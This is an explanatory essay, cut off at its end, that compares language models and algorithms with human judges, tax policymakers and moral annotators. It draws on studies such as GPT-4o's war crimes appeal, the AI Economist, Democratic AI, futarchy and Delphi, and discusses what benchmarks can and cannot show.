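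In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. *Precedent*, an earlier ruling on the same legal point, strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran conclude that whether this makes the model a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what law is.

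### Two generals and two precedents

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn adapted the case from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The *Online Appendix* (2026) to their study contains the file the judges read. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel, training and officers' salaries to an allied force in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing grave crimes against civilians. A trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes and sentenced him to 27 years. The only question on appeal was whether someone aids a crime only if he directs his help specifically at that crime. Both sides accepted that the general's help had not been directed in this way, so he should go free if the law required "specific direction", and otherwise his conviction should stand.

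Each judge considered the case of one of two defendants, who had given the same kind of help. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who later chaired a nationalist party. Ante Horvat was a Croat who became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and his lawyers told the court he deeply regretted the bloodshed. These differences might affect a sentence, but they have no legal bearing on whether either man committed a crime.

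Each judge also saw one of two real precedents. In *Šainović*, the tribunal's appeals judges had examined specific direction at length and rejected it, which favored upholding the conviction. In *Vasiljević*, they had used the words "specifically directed" while explaining how aiding a crime differs from joining a criminal plan. That wording favored the general, but only weakly, because the outcome of the case didn't depend on it. Two defendants and two precedents made four versions of the case file. Each judge had 50 minutes to read the file on a tablet, decide and write a short explanation.

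### What moved judges, students and GPT-4o

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions. The share who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character, so readers could not have learned from them what had influenced the decisions.

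In Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 91 students from elite American law schools produced the opposite result, and GPT-4o resembled them:

| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | None detected | 45 percentage points |
| 91 US law students | Strong | No strong effect |
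| GPT-4o | Strong | None found |
| 299 judges in seven countries | 5–6 points, possibly chance | 9 points, possibly chance |

The last row comes from *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), which gave the case to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India and added the American results. If the defendant made no difference, a gap of about nine points would still appear roughly 6% of the time. Because 29 of the 299 judges were American, the gap in the other six countries was probably closer to five points.

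The original figure of 45 points therefore probably overstates how much sympathy influences judges in general. The contrast between judges and GPT-4o is better supported for precedent than for sympathy. Even when Spamann and colleagues gave some judges a disguised version of the tribunal's ruling on exactly the same facts, the rate of upholding the conviction was only six points lower than with *Šainović*.

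### A car accident in two states

Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more ordinary case in a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They asked 61 federal judges to decide a dispute about a car accident that involved more than one state. The judges first had to choose which state's law applied, which could determine whether damages were capped. In one version the court was in Wyoming, which follows a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened. In another it was in South Dakota, which follows a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

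The judges followed the law about 77% of the time when Wyoming's rule applied and less than half the time when South Dakota's standard applied. With so few judges, this is only weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. Many judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard also seem to have used the older rule. Sympathy had no detectable effect, although *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) mentions some bias toward plaintiffs.

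Posner and his collaborators then gave the case to language models. He described the results in a public lecture in April 2026, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The models applied the governing law with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

### Whether the judges erred

A strict legal formalist would conclude that the judges did badly in both experiments and the models did well. But many lawyers think a judge should also consider *equity*, meaning fairness in the particular case, and depart from a rule when following it would produce an injustice. On that view, a judge who never departs from a rule also makes mistakes.

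Suppose a judge and a model decide 100 appeals and disagree on 20. In each of the 20, the model applied the rule and the judge departed from it. A formalist would count 20 errors by the judge and none by the model. Someone who thinks fairness justified 12 of the departures would count eight errors by the judge and 12 by the model. Someone who thinks it justified only five would count 15 by the judge and five by the model. All three have the same data. The experiments measured how often people and models departed from the law, but couldn't measure how many departures were justified.

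The appeal to equity is less convincing in the war crimes case. The experiment changed several things about the defendant at once, including his nationality, his politics and his remorse. Horvat had also worked with NATO to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian forces, which may have mattered to American judges. If they favored him because he was on their country's side, few people would call that equity. Even remorse is a strange reason to find that a man didn't aid a crime, although it could be a good reason to shorten his sentence.

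Another part of the seven-country study supports the same conclusion. After deciding the appeal, the judges chose a prison term, and their instructions included a randomly chosen example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a larger number tended to give longer sentences. Nobody thinks fairness requires this, so even people who want judges to consider more than rules would count some of the difference between judges and a formalist machine as error.

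The formalist verdict has a weakness too, because the law was unsettled. In the real case, *Prosecutor v. Perišić*, the tribunal's appeals judges required specific direction and acquitted the general. Another panel of the same tribunal later rejected that requirement in *Šainović*. A model that follows whichever precedent is in its file reaches opposite results in the two versions, and neither result shows that the model understood the law better than a judge who thought the precedent was wrong.

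### Which answers researchers can check

Some questions in both cases have correct answers. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* separates accuracy from the other things people want from a judge, and describes misreading a statute or the facts as the most basic kind of failure. In the accident case, researchers can check whether a judge noticed where the injury happened and knew that Wyoming applies the law of the place of injury. The war crimes study included an accidental test of accuracy, because one version of the prosecution's brief stated that *Šainović* had "required" specific direction when the word should have been "rejected". The judges' written reasons suggest that the mistake misled none of them.

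Wyoming's rule gives a definite answer once the facts are clear, so the models' perfect record there is good evidence that they applied it better than the judges did. South Dakota's standard instead requires a court to decide how much each connection to a state matters, and two careful judges can weigh the connections differently. Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and his collaborators counted any departure from the expected answer as an error, but they acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the law gives her. The models' consistency under the standard therefore shows that they kept to one reading of it, which may or may not be the best one.

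A survey could help check the answers to some other legal questions. In the lecture, Posner described a federal appeals judge who had asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. If the law depends on how ordinary people use the word, researchers could ask them, which is more direct than asking a model. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford criticizes the assumption that ChatGPT or Claude is a "lookup engine for American English", because companies tune these models to produce particular kinds of output.

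### Other models and other instructions

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but it kept dismissing sympathy as legally irrelevant. They attribute this tendency to the model's architecture in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. One model and a handful of prompts are weak evidence for that explanation.

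*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with short written cases, covering about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded legal rules. People given either instruction still balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

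So formalism is at least partly a result of the instructions. Whoever writes the prompt chooses whether the model decides the case by law or by justice, and the model takes that choice further than a person would. Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect, unlike in the war crimes appeal, so the models' deference to precedent may depend on the type of case.

The role a model is given also matters. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), researchers gave language models the profiles of different jurors and showed them emotional statements by defendants in controversial criminal cases. The models' early impressions were hard to shift, a defendant's statement could help or hurt him, and ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced the verdicts. The trial was simplified, with no cross-examination, but the results are hard to reconcile with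 the idea that language models are formalists by nature.

The choice of model may matter too. Lawyers have long disputed whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay damages, and Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model now involves legal judgment on this question. If one model's answers consistently favored keeping contracts and another's consistently favored paying to break them, a court that bought either would in effect be taking a side. Sentencing also lacks a correct answer, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. The models came closer to that average than individual judges did, but that doesn't show whether the average is right.

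All the models in these comparisons with people are well behind the best ones available in December 2026. A newer model might be much better at following an instruction to balance law and fairness, but researchers would need to decide what the right balance was before they could score it.

### Posner's doubts about replacing judges

Posner told his audience that law students also tend to apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would say no, but perhaps because students have little experience of running trials or assessing witnesses. Judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's nationality, so GPT-4o's resemblance to students doesn't show that following precedent is a defect.

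He gave three other reasons for doubting that machines will replace judges. Courts belong to a complex system of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. Models learn mainly from the "official story" in published opinions, which may differ from the judges' real reasons. The reasons a model gives may also not be what produced its decision. This last objection applies to people too, since the judges in the war crimes study never mentioned the characteristic that seems to have influenced them most.

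His preference for people is clearest when the arguments are evenly balanced. He would rather have a person flip the coin than a language model, "so we can argue about it." He wants a person whom others can challenge, even if that person doesn't decide better, so a higher score for the model would not address his reason.

### Arbitration of small disputes

Posner thinks machines may come into use first in private arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI platform for this. Such systems could be faster and much cheaper, which matters most when little money is at stake. If a builder and a customer disagree about a $3,000 bill and a hearing would cost each of them $4,000, the alternative to a machine's decision may be no decision, so the machine could be worth using even if it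 doesn't match an excellent judge.

Arbitration also makes the missing benchmark less of a problem. Two parties who want their contract applied as written can agree in advance to a formalist arbitrator, in effect choosing the scoring rule themselves. They can also check some of the results. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court profiled in *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), used to review complaints that lower-court judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. A losing party can spot either failure by reading the decision.

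The argument is weaker when only one side really chooses. A company can require arbitration in terms its customers have to accept, and may also choose the system. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, objects that AI justice is mostly a proprietary product that its owners can adjust in secret and whose reasoning nobody can examine on appeal. He also quotes federal judge Stephanos Bibas, who expects AI to help people who have long lacked legal help, and both could be right. Publishing the instructions and keeping the same model throughout a dispute would address part of Mystal's concern, and customers would have less to lose if they could appeal the machine's decision to a human.

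### Empathy, doubt and responsibility

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, rejects machine judges altogether. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he accepts AI can help judges manage huge volumes of material, but thinks judging requires empathy with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". Empathy can help a judge understand why someone acted as they did, but it can also lead her to favor defendants who resemble her or her allies, which may have happened with Horvat. Sumption adds that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine. That may be true now, but attitudes could change as people get used to AI.

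Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, bases her objection on responsibility. She discusses *Mercy*, a 2026 film in which an AI judge will execute a police officer unless he can lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. In principle, a machine could estimate the probability that he killed his wife better than a jury could, because whether he did it is a question of fact. But the 92% threshold is a value judgment, which makes sense only for someone who thinks executing an innocent person is 11.5 times (0.92 / 0.08) as bad as releasing a murderer. Jurors have no such number, so they have to discuss what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means and whether their doubts call for more discussion or an acquittal. Chakravarti thinks this struggle is part of taking responsibility for punishing someone.

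Her argument is strongest for serious crimes, where a community may want its members to answer for the verdict, and much weaker for a dispute over a builder's bill. It also doesn't show that juries reach better verdicts, and a defendant might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to twelve people who would feel responsible for a wrong decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its answers would come from correlations in legal texts. This argument won't persuade anyone who cares only about outcomes. But building the system would require someone to decide which judges are good. Ryberg's work on sentencing suggests that the same problem arises whenever a system is tested by its agreement with judges.

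### Rules that keep a human judge

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way. Its preamble allows AI to support judges but not replace them, and states that final decisions must remain human-driven. The United States has no comparable national law for its courts. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe the American judiciary's approach as cautious and fragmented, and attribute this to early problems with risk assessment tools, concern for due process and judges' independence, and the decentralized way the courts govern themselves. Legally requiring a human decision makes somebody answerable for the result, but a judge can formally comply by signing whatever a model drafts.

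## Tax policy designed by a learning algorithm

A legislature setting income tax rates has no correct answer to look up, so it has to decide for itself how much lost output it will accept for more equality. Researchers can create a correct answer by writing a formula that scores every outcome and treating the tax rates with the highest score as optimal. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) did this for a small simulated economy. A program that learned by trial and error found tax rates that scored higher than those from a leading formula in tax theory.

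### The simulated economy

Either four or ten simulated workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and each extra coin is worth less to a worker than the one before. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers get equal shares of the revenue.

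The neural networks that control the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher reward. A worker's reward is its own well-being after tax, and the planner's is the score of the whole economy. The workers and the planner adapt to each other, so each side is learning about something that keeps changing. Workers who face high taxes before they know how to earn anything may learn that work is never worthwhile and stop trying. The researchers therefore phased in the penalty for effort and then the taxes, exposed the workers to a wide range of random rates, and only then let the planner start improving its own tax rates.

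The planner's main objective was

score = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all workers have the same amount.

The main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give it in this form:

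tax rate on the next dollar = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here e is how strongly incomes respond to taxes, and a is how quickly incomes thin out toward the top. G is how much an extra dollar counts when it goes to people above a given income, compared with a dollar for the average person. Economists can estimate a and e from data. If a is 2 and e is 0.25, the formula recommends a rate of 67% when G is 0, 50% when G is 0.5 and 29% when G is 0.8. Choosing G requires deciding how much the rich should count, so even this formula combines prediction with judgment.

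Zheng and colleagues first tried their program in a much simpler economy that satisfies Saez's assumptions, and it found nearly the same rates as his formula. In the economy of gatherers and builders, it beat the Saez tax by more than 12% on equality times productivity with four workers, and by 8.6% with ten. The comparison was fairly generous to Saez's formula, because the researchers searched for the value of e that made it score best. In the four-worker economy, that value was around 3, while the usual method of estimating e gave about 0.87.

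The Saez formula did worse mainly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder made it buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorer workers who sold them. High earners also learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax, but the planner still did better.

This is good evidence that the program can optimize in an economy too complicated for the formula. However, having no taxes always produced the most coins and the least equality. The AI's tax rates therefore did not beat a free market on both aims, and someone who cares only about total output would reject them.

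### Social welfare functions

A *social welfare function* is a rule that combines how well each member of a society is doing into one score, which people can then use to rank outcomes. Suppose policy A gives two people incomes of 10 and 2, and policy B gives them 5 each:

| Social welfare function | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 12 | 10 | A |
| Sum of the square roots of incomes | 4.58 | 4.47 | A |
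| Incomes multiplied together | 20 | 25 | B |
| Equality × productivity | 4 | 10 | B |
| Lowest income | 2 | 5 | B |

Taking square roots makes extra income count for less when someone already has a lot, but A still scores higher here. Multiplying the incomes penalizes inequality more heavily, so B scores higher. More income data wouldn't show which row to use, and a better optimizer would only find the best policy for the row it was given.

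Equality times productivity favors the poor more strongly than its name, which suggests an even balance, implies. With four workers, it equals the sum of their coins, weighted by 2 for the poorest, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and 0 for the richest. An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity but lowers equality enough to cancel the gain, so it improves the score only if taxes redistribute some of it. Some people would endorse those weights, but many voters who want "a balance" probably would not.

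Zheng and colleagues also trained the AI planner to maximize the sum of the workers' well-being, with more weight given to those with less money. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of US federal tax rates on this objective, but the US rates often beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity. The AI planner did best on both objectives because the researchers trained it separately for each.

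### Later assessments of the AI Economist

The researchers warned against applying their conclusions to the real world. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a related project on pandemic policy, includes a similar warning. A planner for a pandemic also needs a social welfare function, because somebody has to decide how much unemployment to accept to prevent a death.

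Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review this field, including later work such as simulations of online marketplaces and of how employers set wages. They point out that the AI Economist's planner taxed additional income at more than 50% at every level, and at up to 80% for lower earners, which few governments would consider. These rates overstate the burden, because every worker also received an equal share of the revenue and a low earner could get back more than it paid. But the planner's objective did not account for whether voters would accept its rates.

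According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner's advantage depends on the choice of social welfare function and on people responding to taxes only in the ways the simulation allows. For example, the simulated workers could not hide income or move abroad, though a more realistic simulation could include such responses.

### Replacing the formula with votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid choosing a formula for dividing money themselves. They trained a program to divide it in whatever way would win the most votes from the people receiving it.

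Four people play an investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same smaller amount, or 10 each in the equal version. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three main rival rules divide it very differently:

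| Rule | What a player's share depends on | Richer player gets | Each other player gets | Votes for the AI's rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, as all shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

When everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes, so people tend to contribute less as the game goes on. If a rule takes too much from the richer player, she stops contributing and everyone loses.

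The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. These simulated players voted based on their payouts relative to their starting coins, the measure that had best predicted real votes. The program then adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. The resulting rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

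New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted in a final set of paid rounds. The chance of getting each rule equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The AI's rule won 57.2% of votes against a version trained on perfectly rational simulated players. That version paid the three poorer players so generously that the richer one soon stopped contributing. In another test, 61 former players practiced dividing the money for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the former players' divisions by 62.4% to 37.6%.

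People voted after trying both rules with their own money at stake, so the votes are stronger evidence of their preferences than an opinion poll would be. They don't show that the rule is fair. When players start with unequal amounts, the three poorer ones can outvote the richer one. In the most unequal version of the game, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, so it had no reliable advantage there. The researchers also chose how to combine people's answers and whom to ask, recruiting participants online in Britain and the United States. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and they reject "AI government" as a conclusion from their results.

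Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version that starts with a random rule and improves it through repeated rounds of human voting. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. This version can be trained without choosing rival rules, but someone still has to choose the voters and decide how to count their votes.

### When every policy loses to another

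Votes may also fail to identify a best policy. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each vote for whichever of two policies gives them more money:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ann and Cara prefer X to Y, Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cara prefer Z to X. Each policy loses to another by two votes to one, so no policy is the majority's favorite. A program that kept replacing the current policy with one that a majority preferred would move from X to Z to Y and back to X, and its final answer would depend on when the programmers stopped it. The social welfare functions in the earlier table can't choose between the policies either, because all three produce the same set of incomes.

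Koster and colleagues seem to have avoided such a cycle. In a tournament with simulated players, no other rule in the large family they tested beat the liberal egalitarian one, and the AI's rule then beat it with real players. Their program also had to treat players in the same situation alike, so it couldn't single out Ann or Ben. Legislatures can often single out a group, for example by giving one region or industry a tax break, so cycles could be a more serious problem for a machine that writes real tax laws.

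### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would let people vote on the aims of policy but not on how to achieve them. He calls this system *futarchy* in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000). Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how proposed policies would affect it. Under the basic rule in *Futarchy*, a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise expected national welfare. Hanson told the Clearer Thinking podcast that he wants to "leave the value part alone" and change how democracies gather information.

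Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 1 and somebody proposes a research subsidy. In one market, people trade an asset that will pay out in proportion to national welfare, and all trades are cancelled if the subsidy is rejected. In a second market, people trade the same asset, but all trades are cancelled if the subsidy passes. If the price settles at 0.62 in the first market and 0.60 in the second, the subsidy becomes law. Anyone who thinks 0.62 is too high can expect to profit by selling, so traders have a reason to correct one another's mistakes. AI forecasters could also trade.

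In an essay for the Cato Institute, Hanson concedes that nobody will ever see both outcomes, so nobody can check whether the subsidy added 0.02. He thinks traders would still have a good incentive to estimate the effect well.

The representatives' choices would matter a great deal. Hanson's simplest measure averages the square root of GDP over the future, with later years counting slightly less. Another adds up the square roots of each group's GDP, where the groups might be regions or income groups. In the example of the two policies, adding up square roots favored the unequal one, so people who prefer equal incomes would have to campaign for a different formula. Hanson would also allow measures of lifespan, leisure, happiness and the environment. As an example, he suggests giving any person anywhere a weight of 10% and likely immigrants 50%. Changing those two weights could reverse the market's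 result on an immigration law.

Representatives could also cycle through different weights without settling on any, as Ann, Ben and Cara would with X, Y and Z. Hanson suspects that such cycles are rare today partly because voters know so little about policy, and that better information might make cycles more common. He therefore suggests a slower, more stable legislature with staggered terms.

### Exploiting the welfare measure

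Traders have no reason to consider anything the representatives leave out of the measure. Suppose two neighbors each look after their own children, and a new tax rule leads each to hire the other for $30,000 a year. GDP rises by $60,000, but the children get no more care than before. Traders betting on GDP would be right to predict the increase, and the rule could become law.

The blog post *what a futarchy should maximize* (2005) calls the choice of a welfare measure the weakest part of the case for futarchy. It points out that maximizing GDP could favor commercial software over free alternatives, and proposes maximizing life expectancy instead. But that would favor banning motorcycles, however much people enjoy riding them.

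The incentives could make such gaps worse. In the Cato essay, Hanson suggests charging people perhaps a million dollars to propose a law and paying them ten million if the markets approve it. The payment would be the same whether the law helps people or only raises the number. More accurate traders would not solve this problem, since they would be better at recognizing both kinds of law.

Hanson anticipated much of this and proposed several safeguards. Independent agencies could each measure welfare, with the median as the official figure. Markets would not be allowed to approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured. If representatives tried to get a road built by adding a large bonus for it to the welfare measure, courts could strike the bonus out.

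To deal with honest mistakes, he would add markets where traders bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later, and let those markets veto a proposal. If traders expected representatives to notice the childcare loophole and close it, their bets would block the tax rule. This works only for gaps that representatives want to close. If a policy harms prisoners or foreigners, who have few or no votes, representatives may never change the measure.

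Hanson could reasonably reply that elected governments also pass laws that improve statistics without helping people, and that futarchy only has to do better than those governments. Futarchy is most convincing where people agree on the aims. His example is monetary policy, where specialists mostly agree that growth, inflation and unemployment matter and disagree mainly about how to influence them. Income tax is a harder case, because much of the disagreement is about how much the welfare of the rich should count.

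### Language models as tax planners

Karten and colleagues used a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play both the planner and up to 100 workers, whose skills and backgrounds came from US census data. The planner read a record of earlier tax rates and their scores, then proposed new rates. To calculate the score, the researchers divided each worker's well-being by that worker's pre-tax income and added up the results. The well-being of a worker earning $20,000 therefore counted ten times as much as that of a worker earning $200,000.

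With the seven US tax brackets, the language model's rates scored 93% higher than current federal rates, while rates from a search based on Saez's approach scored 114% higher. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes an improvement over Saez. The search started from the language model's rates, so its higher score also shows how much they could still be improved.

Part of the score depended on opinions about taxes that the researchers had given the workers. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied because it kept 68% of its next dollar, above its target of 65%. Dissatisfaction could halve a worker's well-being. The planner could therefore raise the score by setting rates that matched these opinions, and it would have set different rates if the workers had been given different opinions.

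*TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. In its simulation, the tax rates set by a language model scored best of four systems, ahead of Saez, because they increased equality without reducing productivity much. The two studies used different simulations and different scores, so both results can be correct, and neither is good evidence about how the rates would work in a real country. A current model would probably find higher-scoring rates under either study's measure.

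Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into the job and kept the third about 25% worse off than themselves. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and the score jumped when the winner's tax rates were good and drifted when they were poor.

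## Moral verdicts from language models

Koster and colleagues used votes to score rules for dividing money. Other researchers have used people's opinions to score language models' answers to moral questions of almost any kind, and some have concluded that the models do better than people. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that the models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". Nobody has a list of correct moral answers to check such a claim against. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the subject and found that researchers had instead mainly tested whether models match human judgments about prepared scenarios.

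### Delphi

Delphi is a program that takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". Its makers released it in October 2021 with the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes how Delphi works and where it fails.

The researchers combined four existing datasets into a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. Most of the annotators were educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online. The researchers started from a language model already partly trained in common sense, because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket requires knowing that sockets are dangerous. They then trained it to reproduce the annotators' labels (good, bad or up to the individual) along with a short phrase.

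On examples left out of training, Delphi matched the annotators' labels 92.8% of the time. Its verdicts also changed sensibly with context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

Delphi's accuracy measures how often it agrees with annotators. GPT-4 agreed with them only 79.5% of the time, but it wasn't trained on their labels. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% agreement when the researchers put some labeled examples in its prompt. The examples probably showed it what kind of answer the annotators tended to give, since a few examples are unlikely to have improved its grasp of morality that much.

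The accuracy figure also counts every mistake equally, and most of the test questions were about everyday life. Members of the public asked stranger questions. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website had a new disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a question that people would rarely get wrong. A program can agree with annotators on thousands of everyday questions and still get the most serious ones wrong.

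The researchers tested Delphi for social bias against a different benchmark, the assumption that every group of people has the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 of those rights with 213 groups, and Delphi disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often when the sentence was about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the apparent errors may have been descriptions of how the world treats people.

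Delphi's developers also built a hybrid that combines its predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The hybrid did 3.7% better on hostile questions from the public and 2% worse on the original test. It is therefore an improvement only by some standard other than agreement with the original annotators.

### Averaging moral opinions

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a program like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate it became. They compare it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight and the guessers' errors largely cancelled out. They argue that moral opinions are not estimates of any such quantity. Even if they were, averaging would preserve any prejudice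 that most people share, just as averaging judges' sentences preserves their bias.

They also object to the data. Many of the situations came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, and some of the verdicts aren't about morality. For example, Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is medical advice.

Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think, because giving a verdict means telling someone what they ought to do. Whether a judgment does this depends partly on its wording. "Most of our annotators would disapprove" is a description, but Delphi's "it's wrong" doesn't mention the annotators. Jiang and colleagues do say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should behave, and that publishing its judgments doesn't mean endorsing them.

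Suppose 70% of a large group of annotators approve of an act. One way to score a verdict is to compare it with the opinion of an annotator picked at random. Another is to treat the majority view as the correct answer:

| Who gives the verdict | Agrees with a random annotator | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A model that always reports the majority view | 70% | 100% |
| A random annotator | 58% | 70% |
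| An annotator who disapproves | 30% | 0% |

The 58% is the chance that two random annotators both approve or both disapprove, which is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3. The model scores higher than the typical person on both measures for any question where opinion is divided unequally, and it only has to identify the larger side to do so.

Now suppose the year is 1800, the act is keeping slaves, and 70% of the annotators are in favor. The model gets a perfect score for judging slavery acceptable, and an abolitionist gets zero. If abolitionists later persuade most of the population, the model's verdict changes with the majority and its score stays perfect, even though the two verdicts contradict each other. Talat and colleagues make a related point about 19th-century slavery, 20th-century homophobia and present-day prejudice against Roma people in Europe. Societies changed their minds partly because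 people argued with the majority, and a model that repeats the majority view provides no such dissent.

Majorities are often right about moral questions, as when most people think it is good to help a friend and bad to help a friend spread fake news. A model's agreement with the majority is useful evidence that it has learned ordinary moral rules. It is much weaker evidence that the model judges better than people, because a model that reached a correct view before most people did would score lower for it.

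### Advice that people prefer

Other researchers ask people which of two answers they prefer, one by a model and one by a person. In an early study, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people read a question from an advice column with both ChatGPT's reply and the columnist's. They rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and empathetic.

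In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a passerby and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They selected the best student answer for each act and used GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared each pair without knowing that a computer had written half the answers.

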